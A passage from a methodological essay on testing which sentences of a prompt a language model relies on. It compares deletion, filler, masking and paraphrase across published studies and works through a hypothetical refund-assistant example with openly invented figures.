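Using three removal methods makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one, but Liu and colleagues report only the averages. Weights taken directly from attention had a violation rate of 31% on the simpler models, compared with 43% for random weights. All three methods could have given about 31%, or two could have given 10% and the third 73%, in which case the finding would depend mostly on one way of removing a word. Averaging is a bigger problem in a test of direction, because opposite effects cancel. If deletion lowers the probability of "refuse" by 20 points and filler raises it by 20, the average effect is zero, even though both edits change the model's behaviour considerably.

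*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for parts of GPT-2-small that take over when others fail, reports its results separately for each replacement. The standard method, which removes one part at a time, scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with values from other inputs and 0.699 with random noise. Reporting only their average, 0.69, would have hidden the gap of 0.15 between zeros and means. Averaging is easier to defend within one kind of replacement, such as thirty unrelated sentences, provided the researcher also reports how much the results vary.

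## Do the methods agree when applied to the same text?

Separate results for each removal method are most informative when every method removes the same material from the same text. Otherwise, a gap between deletion and filler may only reflect a difference between the prompts. A few experiments meet this condition, but most of their evidence concerns single words or blocks of words, not sentences. The most systematic comparison, from 2021, used classifiers far smaller than today's models.

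### Five ways to remove the same tokens

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five methods on BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model, with different random seeds, on each of two tasks. SST-2 asks whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in each text at random and removed those same tokens with every method:

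| Method | What the model gets in place of a removed token |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, so the text becomes shorter |
| Mask marker | The marker that stands for a blank in BERT's own training |
| Zero vector | A token whose internal code is all zeros |
| Attention masking | The original token, which the other tokens can't attend to |
| Averaging | BERT's suggestions for the gap, with the classifier's outputs averaged over them |

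Since each method removes the same tokens, Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model.

The mask marker and attention masking did the least harm. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best method ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 points, depending on the model and task. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask marker, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masking. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

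The poor result for averaging is surprising, because BERT's suggestions often restore the original word, which should help accuracy. The reason may be that when most of the tokens are missing, BERT has to fill in much of the sentence, and a wrong word can easily turn a positive review into a negative one. If so, part of the gap comes from false information rather than unfamiliar text, and accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity.

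The ranking may also depend on the kind of model. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in blanks marked by a mask token, so that token was common in their training inputs. Most current language models are trained to predict the next token and have no mask token.

#### Training the model on ablated text

If unfamiliarity causes the disagreement, making the altered text familiar should remove it. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding an ablated copy of every training example, with the same label. Each copy kept 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. They did this with BERT on SNLI for every method except averaging, which would have taken too much compute.

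Accuracy on ablated text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the methods almost disappeared. The largest reported difference was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. This is good evidence that much of the original disagreement came from unfamiliar input, since all the methods still removed the same words.

The extra training also made words appear less important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. The average drop was 55.8 points for the ordinary model and 31.6 points for the one trained on ablated text. The 24-point difference may partly be an artefact of strange input, but a model that often has to answer from half a passage may also learn to rely on more words, so that removing any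 given set of them really does matter less.

A shop that fine-tuned the refund assistant on prompts with missing sentences would get more consistent ablation results, but those results would describe a different assistant from the one that refused the refund.

### When the seed decides the score

Hase and colleagues think the usual objection to off-distribution inputs, that accuracy may drop because the inputs are strange, is too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the tokens is unambiguously what changed the prediction, and that asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar means asking about a different model.

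They argue that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. When the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, the model hasn't learned how to respond to it. Its response then depends largely on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on its prior, the tendencies that come from the designers' choices rather than the data.

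They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with the mask marker and compares the outputs:

importance(word) = f(word) − f(marker)

The marker never appears in the sentiment data, so nothing in those data determines f(marker), yet it enters every score. Suppose that two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy gives the marker 0.40 and the other gives it 0.80, the importance of "great" is

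0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 or 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

although both copies learned the same thing about "great". Hase and colleagues call such scores *socially misaligned*, because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

#### Does this apply to large models?

The argument depends on the model having had no relevant training data, which is much less plausible for a model trained on a large part of the web. That training data includes pages with missing paragraphs, abrupt changes of subject and badly edited forms. When we delete a sentence from the refund prompt, the result is probably within the range of texts the model has learned to handle, so the change in its output is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

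A learned reaction can still mislead. The model may have learned that an abrupt jump suggests a carelessly written request, and become more cautious for that reason. That reaction would come from the training data, as Hase and colleagues want, but would have nothing to do with the nine returns. So varied training weakens their argument against deletion, although the deletion is still a compound treatment.

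Their argument holds up better for edits that hardly any text contains, such as a zeroed token or a long gap in the position numbers. In Liu's study, for example, filler did much more harm when the model could not attend to it than when it could. Sonnet was the only model in the stacking task that had trouble with repeated filler, and this reaction also seems to depend on how the model was trained.

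A direct test would be to train the same large model several times with different seeds and compare how the copies react to the same ablation. That is affordable for BERT but hardly for a frontier model. Comparing models from different companies is a poor substitute, because they also differ in training data. So it remains a matter of judgement how much of a large model's reaction to an odd prompt depends on its seed.

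### Deleting or masking function words

In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) compared deletion with attention masking in small models. Function words, such as "the", "that" and "was", carry little content but help to mark the structure of a sentence. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on Wikipedia text, and trained other versions of it on altered English in which they had, for instance, shuffled the function words or moved them away from the edges of phrases.

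They then tested the models on pairs of sentences, such as "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In one ablation, they deleted the function words, which left "Brian thought Rebecca criticizing him". In the other, they kept the words in place but blocked all attention to and from them.

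Deletion did more harm than masking, and masking gave less stable results across training runs. But the two methods agreed on which models relied on function words. Under both, models trained on natural English lost a lot of accuracy, while models trained on shuffled function words lost little. This makes sense, because shuffled function words are a poor guide to structure.

The methods disagreed on a finer comparison. Under masking, models that had learned English with displaced function words lost more than those that had learned natural English. Yang, Getz and Wilcox's explanation is that masking hides which function word is present but leaves the content words in their original positions, so it does the most harm to a model that depends on the identity of function words and the least to one that can also use position.

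The same difference could explain why deletion did more harm overall, since it removes the words and also moves the remaining ones together. But deletion also produces ungrammatical sentences such as "Brian thought Rebecca criticizing him", and a model trained on Wikipedia will have seen few like it. The comparison can't separate these causes. Familiarity isn't the whole explanation, though. Yang, Getz and Wilcox also trained models on text without any function words, where such sentences were normal, and these had the lowest accuracy of all their GPT-2 models on the grammar test, so the shortened sentences were evidently missing some information.

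### Six versions of a repeated block

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tests the widest range of replacements. It studies how repeating a word affects later predictions, using a prompt that begins with 30 copies of a target word and continues with "The word I keep thinking about is". Wang measured the probability that a model would complete the sentence with the target word. An ablation on four models kept the 30 copies, cut them to three, deleted them or replaced them with 30 other words. Three of the models predict the next word, while ModernBERT fills in a blank at the end of the sentence.

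| What stands before the sentence | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the target | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 3 copies of the target | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "table", 30 times | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 words related to the target | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

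Deletion, random nouns and the repeated word "table" agree almost perfectly. Each removes the only reason to expect the target word, so that word's probability falls to nearly zero. Using thirty words of filler instead of deletion made no meaningful difference on this scale, whether the filler was varied or repetitive.

The agreement partly depends on the scale. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 look much the same in such a table, but they differ by ln 10 = 2.3 in log-probability, which most leave-one-out scores use. The effects of deletion and random nouns could therefore be quite different when measured in log-probability.

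#### What related words leave behind

The related words are a clear case of leakage. They don't include the target itself, but they suggest its subject, and the target keeps a probability of 0.012 to 0.031. For ModernBERT, the measured drop in probability is

0.260 − 0.031 = 0.229

compared with 0.259 after deletion, so the related words hide about an eighth of the effect. For OLMo they hide almost a third. In log-probability the loss is larger. ModernBERT's drop is ln(0.260 / 0.031) = 2.1 with related words and about 5.6 with deletion, so the leak hides more than half of it. These comparisons are approximate, because Wang could only run the related-word version for targets that had a prepared list of related words.

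The related words also introduce competing answers. Words related to the target had a combined probability of 0.003 to 0.015 with 30 copies of the target, and 0.105 to 0.316 with the related block. A filler on the same subject can therefore both leak the original information and make competing answers more likely. In the refund prompt, a sentence about exchanges might preserve some suspicion of the customer and also give the model a new reason to approve or refuse.

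#### Cutting part of the block

Cutting the block to three copies changed the direction of the effect. It raised the target's probability by 0.059 on Qwen2.5-1.5B (95% interval 0.046 to 0.072) and by 0.034 on ModernBERT, but lowered it by 0.015 on OLMo (0.009 to 0.022). On Qwen2.5-7B the interval included zero. Wang had found in a wider set of 13 models that, when the model has to recall the word in a new sentence, extra copies help at first and then tend to hurt. The best number of copies differs between models, and for OLMo three is too few.

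A researcher who removed all 30 copies would conclude that they made the target more likely in all four models. A researcher who removed only 27 would conclude that those 27 made it less likely in two of the models. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect of all the copies together and the second measures the effect of 27 copies when three others are still in the text.

### Synonym, near-category word or removal

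Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, edited short instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step" in three ways. They replaced each word with synonyms, replaced it with *co-hyponyms* (other members of the same category, such as "blue" for "green"), or removed it. GPT-4 proposed the replacements. Two filters then discarded variants whose meaning had changed too much or that GPT-4 judged ungrammatical, which left about nine variants per word.

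For tasks with a definite answer, their *ZIP score* is the percentage of answers that change, averaged over the variants and the test questions. It pools the three kinds of edit, so a single score can't reveal whether they agree. Suppose that removing a word changes 80% of the answers and each of eight replacements changes 20%:

(80 + 8 × 20) / 9 = 27

The score is close to the result for the replacements alone, because removal contributes at most one variant and sometimes none. For example, removing "work" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which the grammar filter rejects.

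The filter can also let through a removal that changes far more than intended. One instruction reads "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description." Without "irrelevant", the sentence is still grammatical and passed both filters, but it now allows the model to ignore the problem.

#### A disagreement about "Repeat"

Gohari Sadr and colleagues validated the ZIP score on 20 instructions, deciding beforehand which word should matter in each, such as "green" in "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score ranked that word highest in 90% of the instructions, while LIME, which only removes words, did so in 60%. On three other models, the ZIP score ranked the chosen word highest in 90 to 100% of the instructions and LIME in 55 to 80%.

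Their printed examples show how removal and replacement can disagree. For "Repeat the term mirror", the ZIP score picked "mirror" and LIME picked "Repeat". GPT-4o mini responded to variants of the instruction as follows:

| Instruction | Edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the term mirror. | none | Mirror |
| Recite the term mirror. | synonym for "Repeat" | Mirror |
| the term mirror. | "Repeat" removed | Reflection |
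| Repeat the term glass. | "mirror" replaced | Glass |

"Repeat" appears unimportant when it is replaced with a synonym but very important when it is removed, because without a verb the prompt no longer includes an instruction to repeat anything. The synonym tests whether the answer depends on that particular verb, while removal tests whether it depends on having an instruction at all. Gohari Sadr and colleagues count LIME's choice as an error, but it is a reasonable answer to the second question.

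The validation therefore somewhat favours replacement. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the edit, since LIME removes several words at once and estimates their separate effects with a linear model. Some of the 30-percentage-point gap may come from that procedure rather than from removal itself.

#### Single cases in both directions

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's answer. In one maths problem, six members of a book club each pay for snacks, six hardcover books and six paperbacks. When the prompt included "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information", GPT-4o mini gave the correct total of $2,412. With "unrelated" in place of "irrelevant", it counted only one book of each kind and answered $1,152. On another problem, removing "step-by-step" turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

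These cases show that an answer can change with either kind of edit, but not which kind has the larger effect. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran the models with some randomness in their output, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. They compared the variants with repeated runs of the original instruction to decide which words had a significant effect, but that test also evaluates the edits as a group.

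### Whole sentences in current models

A limited search found no experiment that compared deletion, filler and paraphrase on the same sentences in prompts for current models. The closest studies each cover part of the question. In *CUE-R*, removing a whole piece of evidence lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount as replacing it. The comparison of gender swaps with paraphrases on medical questions shows how much rewording alone can affect results, but neither edit removes a sentence.

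The results for words may not hold for sentences. A removed sentence is usually a smaller share of the text than the tokens removed in the experiments on BERT. The sentence about the nine returns makes up 17% of the refund prompt, slightly less than the smallest share that Hase and colleagues tried, and it would be less than 1% of a prompt several pages long. Removing a smaller share should make the altered text less strange and the methods' results more similar. But a sentence can do things that a random token seldom does, such as establishing what "This pattern" refers to, and each method deals with that differently.

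Close agreement may also have been easier to reach in Wang's table than it would be in the refund case. Once the repeated block was gone, nothing in the prompt favoured the target word over thousands of others, so its probability could only fall to nearly zero. The refund assistant chooses between two answers, and the rest of the prompt still contains reasons for both. Without the sentence about the returns, the probability of "refuse" could settle almost anywhere, so the replacement could affect it much more.

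## When does an ablation miss a sentence that the model used?

Suppose the shop deletes the sentence about the nine returns and the assistant still replies "refuse". The model may still have used that sentence when it was in the prompt. The prompt may state or imply the same fact elsewhere, and a model can also know a fact from its training. Or the other reasons to refuse may be strong enough that removing one doesn't change the reply.

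### Two sentences with one fact

Say the refund prompt also contains the line "Account note: nine returns since January." To prevent any deletion from breaking a reference, the policy sentence reads "Section 4 of the returns policy covers repeated returns" in every version. The probabilities might then be:

| What the prompt contains | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Target sentence and account note | 0.95 |
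| Account note only | 0.94 |
| Target sentence only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing either sentence alone changes almost nothing, and removing both changes the answer. In log-probability, the drops are

ln(0.95 / 0.94) = 0.01 for each sentence alone and ln(0.95 / 0.30) = 1.15 for both.

A leave-one-out test would rank both sentences among the least important in the prompt.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller writes about parts inside a neural network, but the argument also applies to sentences.

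One objection is that models produce probabilities, so a sensitive measure should detect even a partial cause, and the target sentence here has an effect of 0.01. Mueller replies that causes with similar effects are still hard to find one at a time, and that researchers usually ignore effects below some threshold. A sham deletion would probably have an effect at least as large as 0.01. But Mueller also concedes that several causes inside a network often add up, so that each one can be detected. Two sentences may likewise make a model more confident than one does, in which case deleting either would have a clear effect.

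Some researchers consider a score of zero correct for a repeated sentence. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, define a sentence's contribution as

contribution(i) = I(sentence i ; output | all other sentences)

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that sentence i reveals about the output to someone who already knows the other sentences. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero. They want this result because crediting every repetition would suggest that several independent sources had agreed. In their example, two people give a traveller the same directions to a café, and they argue that the credit should go mainly to the first. But their formula gives both people zero, since each repeats the other. For the shop, a zero correctly shows that the assistant can do without the target sentence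 as long as the account note is there. It doesn't show that the assistant would decide the same way without knowing about the returns.

### How often do documents repeat a fact?

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such repetitions in MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs that marks where the evidence for each answer is. In 19.5% of 154 questions, a required fact also appeared outside the marked evidence, with the same value. Among questions about financial reports, 9 of 17 had such a copy. They searched with a language model, which missed some copies that two human reviewers found, so the true share across all the questions may be nearer 30%.

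They then gave four models six pages at a time, including the marked evidence and a copy, and covered either the marked evidence or every known instance of the fact. The results are for questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing covered:

| Model | Questions | Still correct with marked evidence covered | Still correct with every instance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
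| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first edit but not after the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10%. When a fact had no known copy, covering the marked evidence left only 11 to 33% of answers correct. These results show that a copy can hide most of an answer's dependence on the evidence. They don't measure how often single deletions fail in general, because the samples are small and every input contained a copy by design. Yuan and colleagues stress that even covering every instance can't show which one the model read.

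A method that removes random subsets of the text does better, because it sometimes removes both copies. In the refund example, deleting the target sentence lowers the log-probability of "refuse" by 0.01 when the note is present and by ln(0.94 / 0.30) = 1.14 when it is absent. If the note is present half the time, the average is

(0.01 + 1.14) / 2 = 0.58

Each sentence gets half of the joint effect. Yuan and colleagues found a similar split when they ran the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues on the text-only model. With copies in the input, the marked passage scored about a third as much as an uncopied passage, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All instances of a fact together scored about as much as one uncopied passage. So the method detected the fact's influence, but a researcher who looked only at the top few passages could have missed it.

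### When the model already knows the fact

If the model learned a fact in training, that knowledge works like another copy of the fact, which no edit to the prompt can delete. The refund assistant presumably learned nothing about this customer in training, but many prompts contain facts that are also common on the web.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by adding knowledge to models. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions alongside passages from those texts and passages the models had not trained on. They ran four attribution methods before and after the fine-tuning. Scores tended to fall after fine-tuning for the three methods that score a passage by its effect on the response's probability, as we would expect if the models needed the passages less. The passages' rankings also changed, with before-and-after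 agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Fine-tuning can change more than a model's knowledge, so the added knowledge may not explain all of the reordering.

A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, they were right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

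#### Finding the source of a claim

*Cited but Unused* used an independent test of whether a claim came from the prompt or from memory. Six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered factual questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model reported the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when the edited passages gave that date for the first iPhone, but it still answered 1037 when they gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

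The researchers then checked whether leave-one-out deletion could tell the two kinds of claim apart. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from the passages gets a higher score than a randomly chosen claim from memory. Suppose three claims from the passages score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and two from memory score 0.3 and 0.1. The claim from the passages scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so

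AUROC = 5 / 6 = 0.83

A perfect method gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. Leave-one-out got 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models. Removing all the passages at once got 0.619 to 0.751.

The researchers think deleting a passage tests something different from giving it a false date. Deletion removes the passage's support for every possible date, while a false date forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the original date, deletion causes only a small drop, whichever source the model had used.

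Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, so deleting the passages would have left those answers unchanged. But when the passages contained a false value, the model reported it for 191 of the 220. These claims resemble the two sentences about returns. The model's memory was enough to produce the answer, and the passages were enough to override that memory. When the passages in the original prompt gave the same date as the model's memory, neither edit can show which one the model relied on.

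Altering a fact can also miss a model's dependence on a passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that ignores an implausible date may still have relied on the passage when the date was plausible.

#### What the edit leaves behind

The first version of this experiment also missed some of the model's dependence on the passages because the researchers changed the text but not the titles. The title "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the year after they had changed it to 2029 in the text, and they counted answers the model took from the title as memory. In the corrected version, they edited the titles too and dropped cases where the question contained the value. The share of claims that Qwen2.5-7B seemed to draw from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

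Later sentences can also reveal a deleted fact, as "This pattern" does in the original refund prompt. Unlike a title, a sentence that only implies the fact may share no words with the deleted one, so searching the prompt for "nine" or "returned" may miss it.

### Puzzles where the answer needs the deleted text

It would be easier to recognise a missed dependence if we knew beforehand that the answer required the deleted text. Linguistics puzzles come close to this. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then asks for new translations, and solvers should need nothing beyond the examples. For each example j, they calculate a *Question Damage Score*:

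D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j

A word counts as needed if it appears in the question or its official answer. For example, in a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In the other seven, the examples repeated enough words that the solver could do without any single example.

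From every puzzle they deleted the example with the highest score, and told the models to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer from what remained. The scores barely changed:

| Model | Average score, full puzzle | Average score, example deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 |

The deleted examples may still have been important. If a puzzle has ten questions and only two need the deleted example, deleting it can lower the score by at most 0.2. Averaging over all ten questions makes the effect look smaller. The same would happen if the shop judged the nine returns by their average effect on refunds, delivery dates and jacket sizes.

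Results on individual puzzles are harder to explain. Gemini also judged whether the shortened puzzles were still solvable, given the original and its answers. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On seven of those it scored higher, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the models may remember these published puzzles or related patterns from training. But Gemini attempted each version only once, so some of the improvements may be luck. A tie can also occur when the model had already got the damaged questions wrong in the original, because its score on those questions could not fall.

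The damage score is approximate. It treats any text between spaces as one word, so a word can count as lost even if its stem and ending both appear in other examples. Majmudar and Filatova also limit the method to tasks where outside knowledge doesn't help. On other tasks, a model can answer from memory when an example is missing, so we can't interpret the effect of deleting that example.

### When the answer was already certain

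A prompt can contain other reasons for the same answer even if it states the fact only once. If the jacket also came back torn, the assistant might refuse whether or not the prompt mentions the nine returns. The answer then stays the same although its probability shifts, as happened with the professors and nurses in Bias in Bios.

The drop in log-probability can hide much of that shift too. Suppose the target sentence adds two units to the log-odds of "refuse", ln(p / (1 − p)), in two different prompts:

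| Log-odds with → without the sentence | Probability of "refuse" | Does the answer flip? | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 → 2.6 | 0.99 → 0.93 | no | 0.06 |
| 1.0 → −1.0 | 0.73 → 0.27 | yes | 1.00 |

For a choice between two answers, the sentence changes the log-odds equally in both cases, but the drop in probability is about sixteen times smaller where the answer was nearly certain. The right measure depends on the aim. A shop that wants to know whether removing the sentence would have changed this refusal can use the drop in probability, even if it is small. If the shop wants to know whether the assistant counts returns against customers, the change in log-odds is more informative, and so are tests on requests with no other strong reason to refuse.

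### Which of these failures can a better replacement fix?

Changing the replacement helps when the replacement reveals the fact, as a paraphrase does. A better filler doesn't change the account note, the torn jacket or the model's training, so averaging over thirty fillers would only give a more precise estimate of the same tiny effect.

Removing every copy of a repeated fact at once works, but someone has to find the copies. Testing every pair of sentences in a 50-sentence prompt takes 1,225 runs and would still miss a fact stated three times. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for passages that might contain it, and check each one. Masking the confirmed passages lowered the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% on the three models they compared. Masking every block that contained a key number or phrase, without checking, lowered it to 8–21%. But this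 covered three times as much of the pages and changed 9.5% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 3.3% when masking only confirmed passages. Larger removals also shorten the prompt more and can break more references.

Mueller recommends inserting a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the refund example, adding the target sentence to the prompt with neither mention of returns raises "refuse" from 0.30 to 0.94, so the sentence can sway the decision when it is the only mention of returns.

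A different remedy is needed when the model learned the fact in training. *Cited but Unused* replaced the fact with a false one, so that the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. But the false fact is new information, and the model may detect the error. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, the answer included both dates and an objection that the source looked wrong. The shop would have a similar problem if it changed "nine items" to "no items" but forgot to change the account note. The two sentences would then conflict, and the assistant's reply might depend on how it handles contradictions.

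## How should the conditions be combined and read?

Every edit to a prompt has side effects, but different edits have different ones. By running several edits on the same prompt, a researcher can therefore exclude explanations one at a time. For the refund prompt, the full set of comparisons is:

| Version | Compared with | Explanation the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Further runs of the full prompt | The answer varies by chance |
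| Target sentence deleted | A harmless sentence deleted nearby | Any cut of that size would change the answer |
| Target sentence replaced with filler | The harmless sentence replaced with filler | The filler changes the answer wherever it stands |
| Several fillers | One another | One filler's content is responsible |
| Paraphrase | Full prompt | Any rewording would change the answer |
| Information-removing rewrite | Paraphrase that changes as many tokens | Rewording caused the change, not the lost fact |

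The sham edits should match the real ones in length and position. The line about Tuesday has six words and the target sentence has eight, so the shop could lengthen the line to "The parcel arrived at noon on a Tuesday."

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why position matters. Six open models used short profiles of several candidates to answer questions such as which of two films had the director who died later. Each model also named a candidate it had ruled out and a fact missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the fact to that profile and asked again. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

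With four candidates, supplying the fact worked better than adding the irrelevant sentence to the same profile. Among the questions where only one of the two sentences made the model choose the edited candidate, the fact did so 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (interval 1.54 to 8.26). But the strongest result came from the runs with six candidates, where the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned candidate's (p = 0.0008 after correction for multiple tests). If Rastogi had put the irrelevant sentence only in the unmentioned profile, this effect of location could have been mistaken for an effect of content. Similarly, a sham edit at the start of a long refund prompt may understate how much any edit next to the policy sentence affects the answer.

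Length and position can be matched closely when the text consists of separate passages. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) took questions that a model had answered incorrectly from retrieved passages, and either added missing evidence or deleted irrelevant passages. The deletions shortened the prompt by about 451 tokens on average. The controls used unrelated material in the same positions and kept the average difference in prompt length below 0.2 tokens. The correction rate was still 22.3 percentage points higher than the control's when evidence was added, and 10.1 points higher when irrelevant passages were deleted.

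### What each pattern of results permits

In the following table, an edit "has an effect" if it changes the answer more than its control does.

| Result | Reading it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, all fillers and the rewrite have an effect in the same direction, and the paraphrase does not | The answer depends on the target sentence's information | Whether the fact acts directly or through a later sentence that refers to it |
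| Deletion and sham deletion change the answer equally | The test gives no evidence that the content matters | Whether side effects hide a real dependence |
| Only deletion has an effect | The gap or a lost reference may matter | Whether the replacements leak the fact |
| Only one filler has an effect | That filler's content probably affects the answer | Whether deletion and the other fillers hide a real dependence |
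| The paraphrase and the rewrite change the answer equally | Sensitivity to wording could explain both changes | Whether the paraphrase kept the meaning, and whether the changes go in the same direction |
| No edit changes the answer | This answer may not need the sentence | Whether a repeated fact, the model's memory or another strong reason hides its use |

Vohra and colleagues' deletion results on HybridQA fit part of the first row, because removing the relevant passage did far more harm than removing another passage of similar length.

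*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) gives an example of the second row. It tested models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. On 93 papers, removing evidence lowered one of the scores by 0.031 standard deviations more than removing neutral text did, but the interval ran from a drop of 0.073 to a rise of 0.011. The test neither shows that this score depends on the evidence nor rules out a modest dependence. Rewording moved the same score by an average of 0.082 standard deviations in either direction, compared with 0.125 for removing evidence. These averages come from different sets of papers, but they suggest that wording alone can have an effect of similar size.

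### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the shop runs six versions of the refund prompt 400 times each, with some randomness in the assistant's answers. All the figures are invented. The shop leaves out the information-removing rewrite because "some items" would still reveal a history of returns.

| Version | Approvals in 400 runs | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 160 | 40% |
| Nine returns deleted | 280 | 70% |
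| Tuesday line deleted (sham) | 180 | 45% |
| Nine returns replaced with filler | 220 | 55% |
| Tuesday line replaced with filler (sham) | 172 | 43% |
| Nine returns paraphrased | 168 | 42% |

Deleting the nine returns raises approval by 30 percentage points, but deleting the Tuesday line also raises it by 5. To get the net effect, we subtract the sham's change from the real edit's change:

deletion: (70 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 70 − 45 = 25 points

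filler: (55 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 55 − 43 = 12 points

The 40% cancels out, so an error in that figure can't change either net effect. The shop still needs the full prompt to see how much each sham changes the answer and to judge the paraphrase.

The standard error of a difference between two approval rates p₁ and p₂, each from n separate runs, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the net effect of deletion, this gives

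√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 400) = 0.034

or 3.4 points. The same calculation gives 3.5 points for filler. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 95% intervals of 18 to 32 points for deletion and 5 to 19 for filler. Both exclude zero, so chance is a poor explanation for either effect. The paraphrase raised approval by 2 points, with an interval of −5 to 9. A reaction to wording could therefore account for much of the filler effect, but hardly for the whole deletion effect.

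These intervals apply only to this prompt. To learn how the assistant treats returns in general, the shop would have to test many different refund requests.

#### Explaining the 13-point gap

Deletion and filler both remove the nine returns, but their net effects differ by 13 points. The standard error of this gap is

√(0.034² + 0.035²) = 0.049

so the interval runs from about 3 to 23 points. The gap is probably real, and it has at least two plausible explanations.

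One is the broken reference. After deletion, "this pattern" refers to a Tuesday, while after the filler it refers to repainted walls, and the assistant may treat the two differently. Subtracting the shams' effects doesn't remove this problem, because the shams leave the reference intact.

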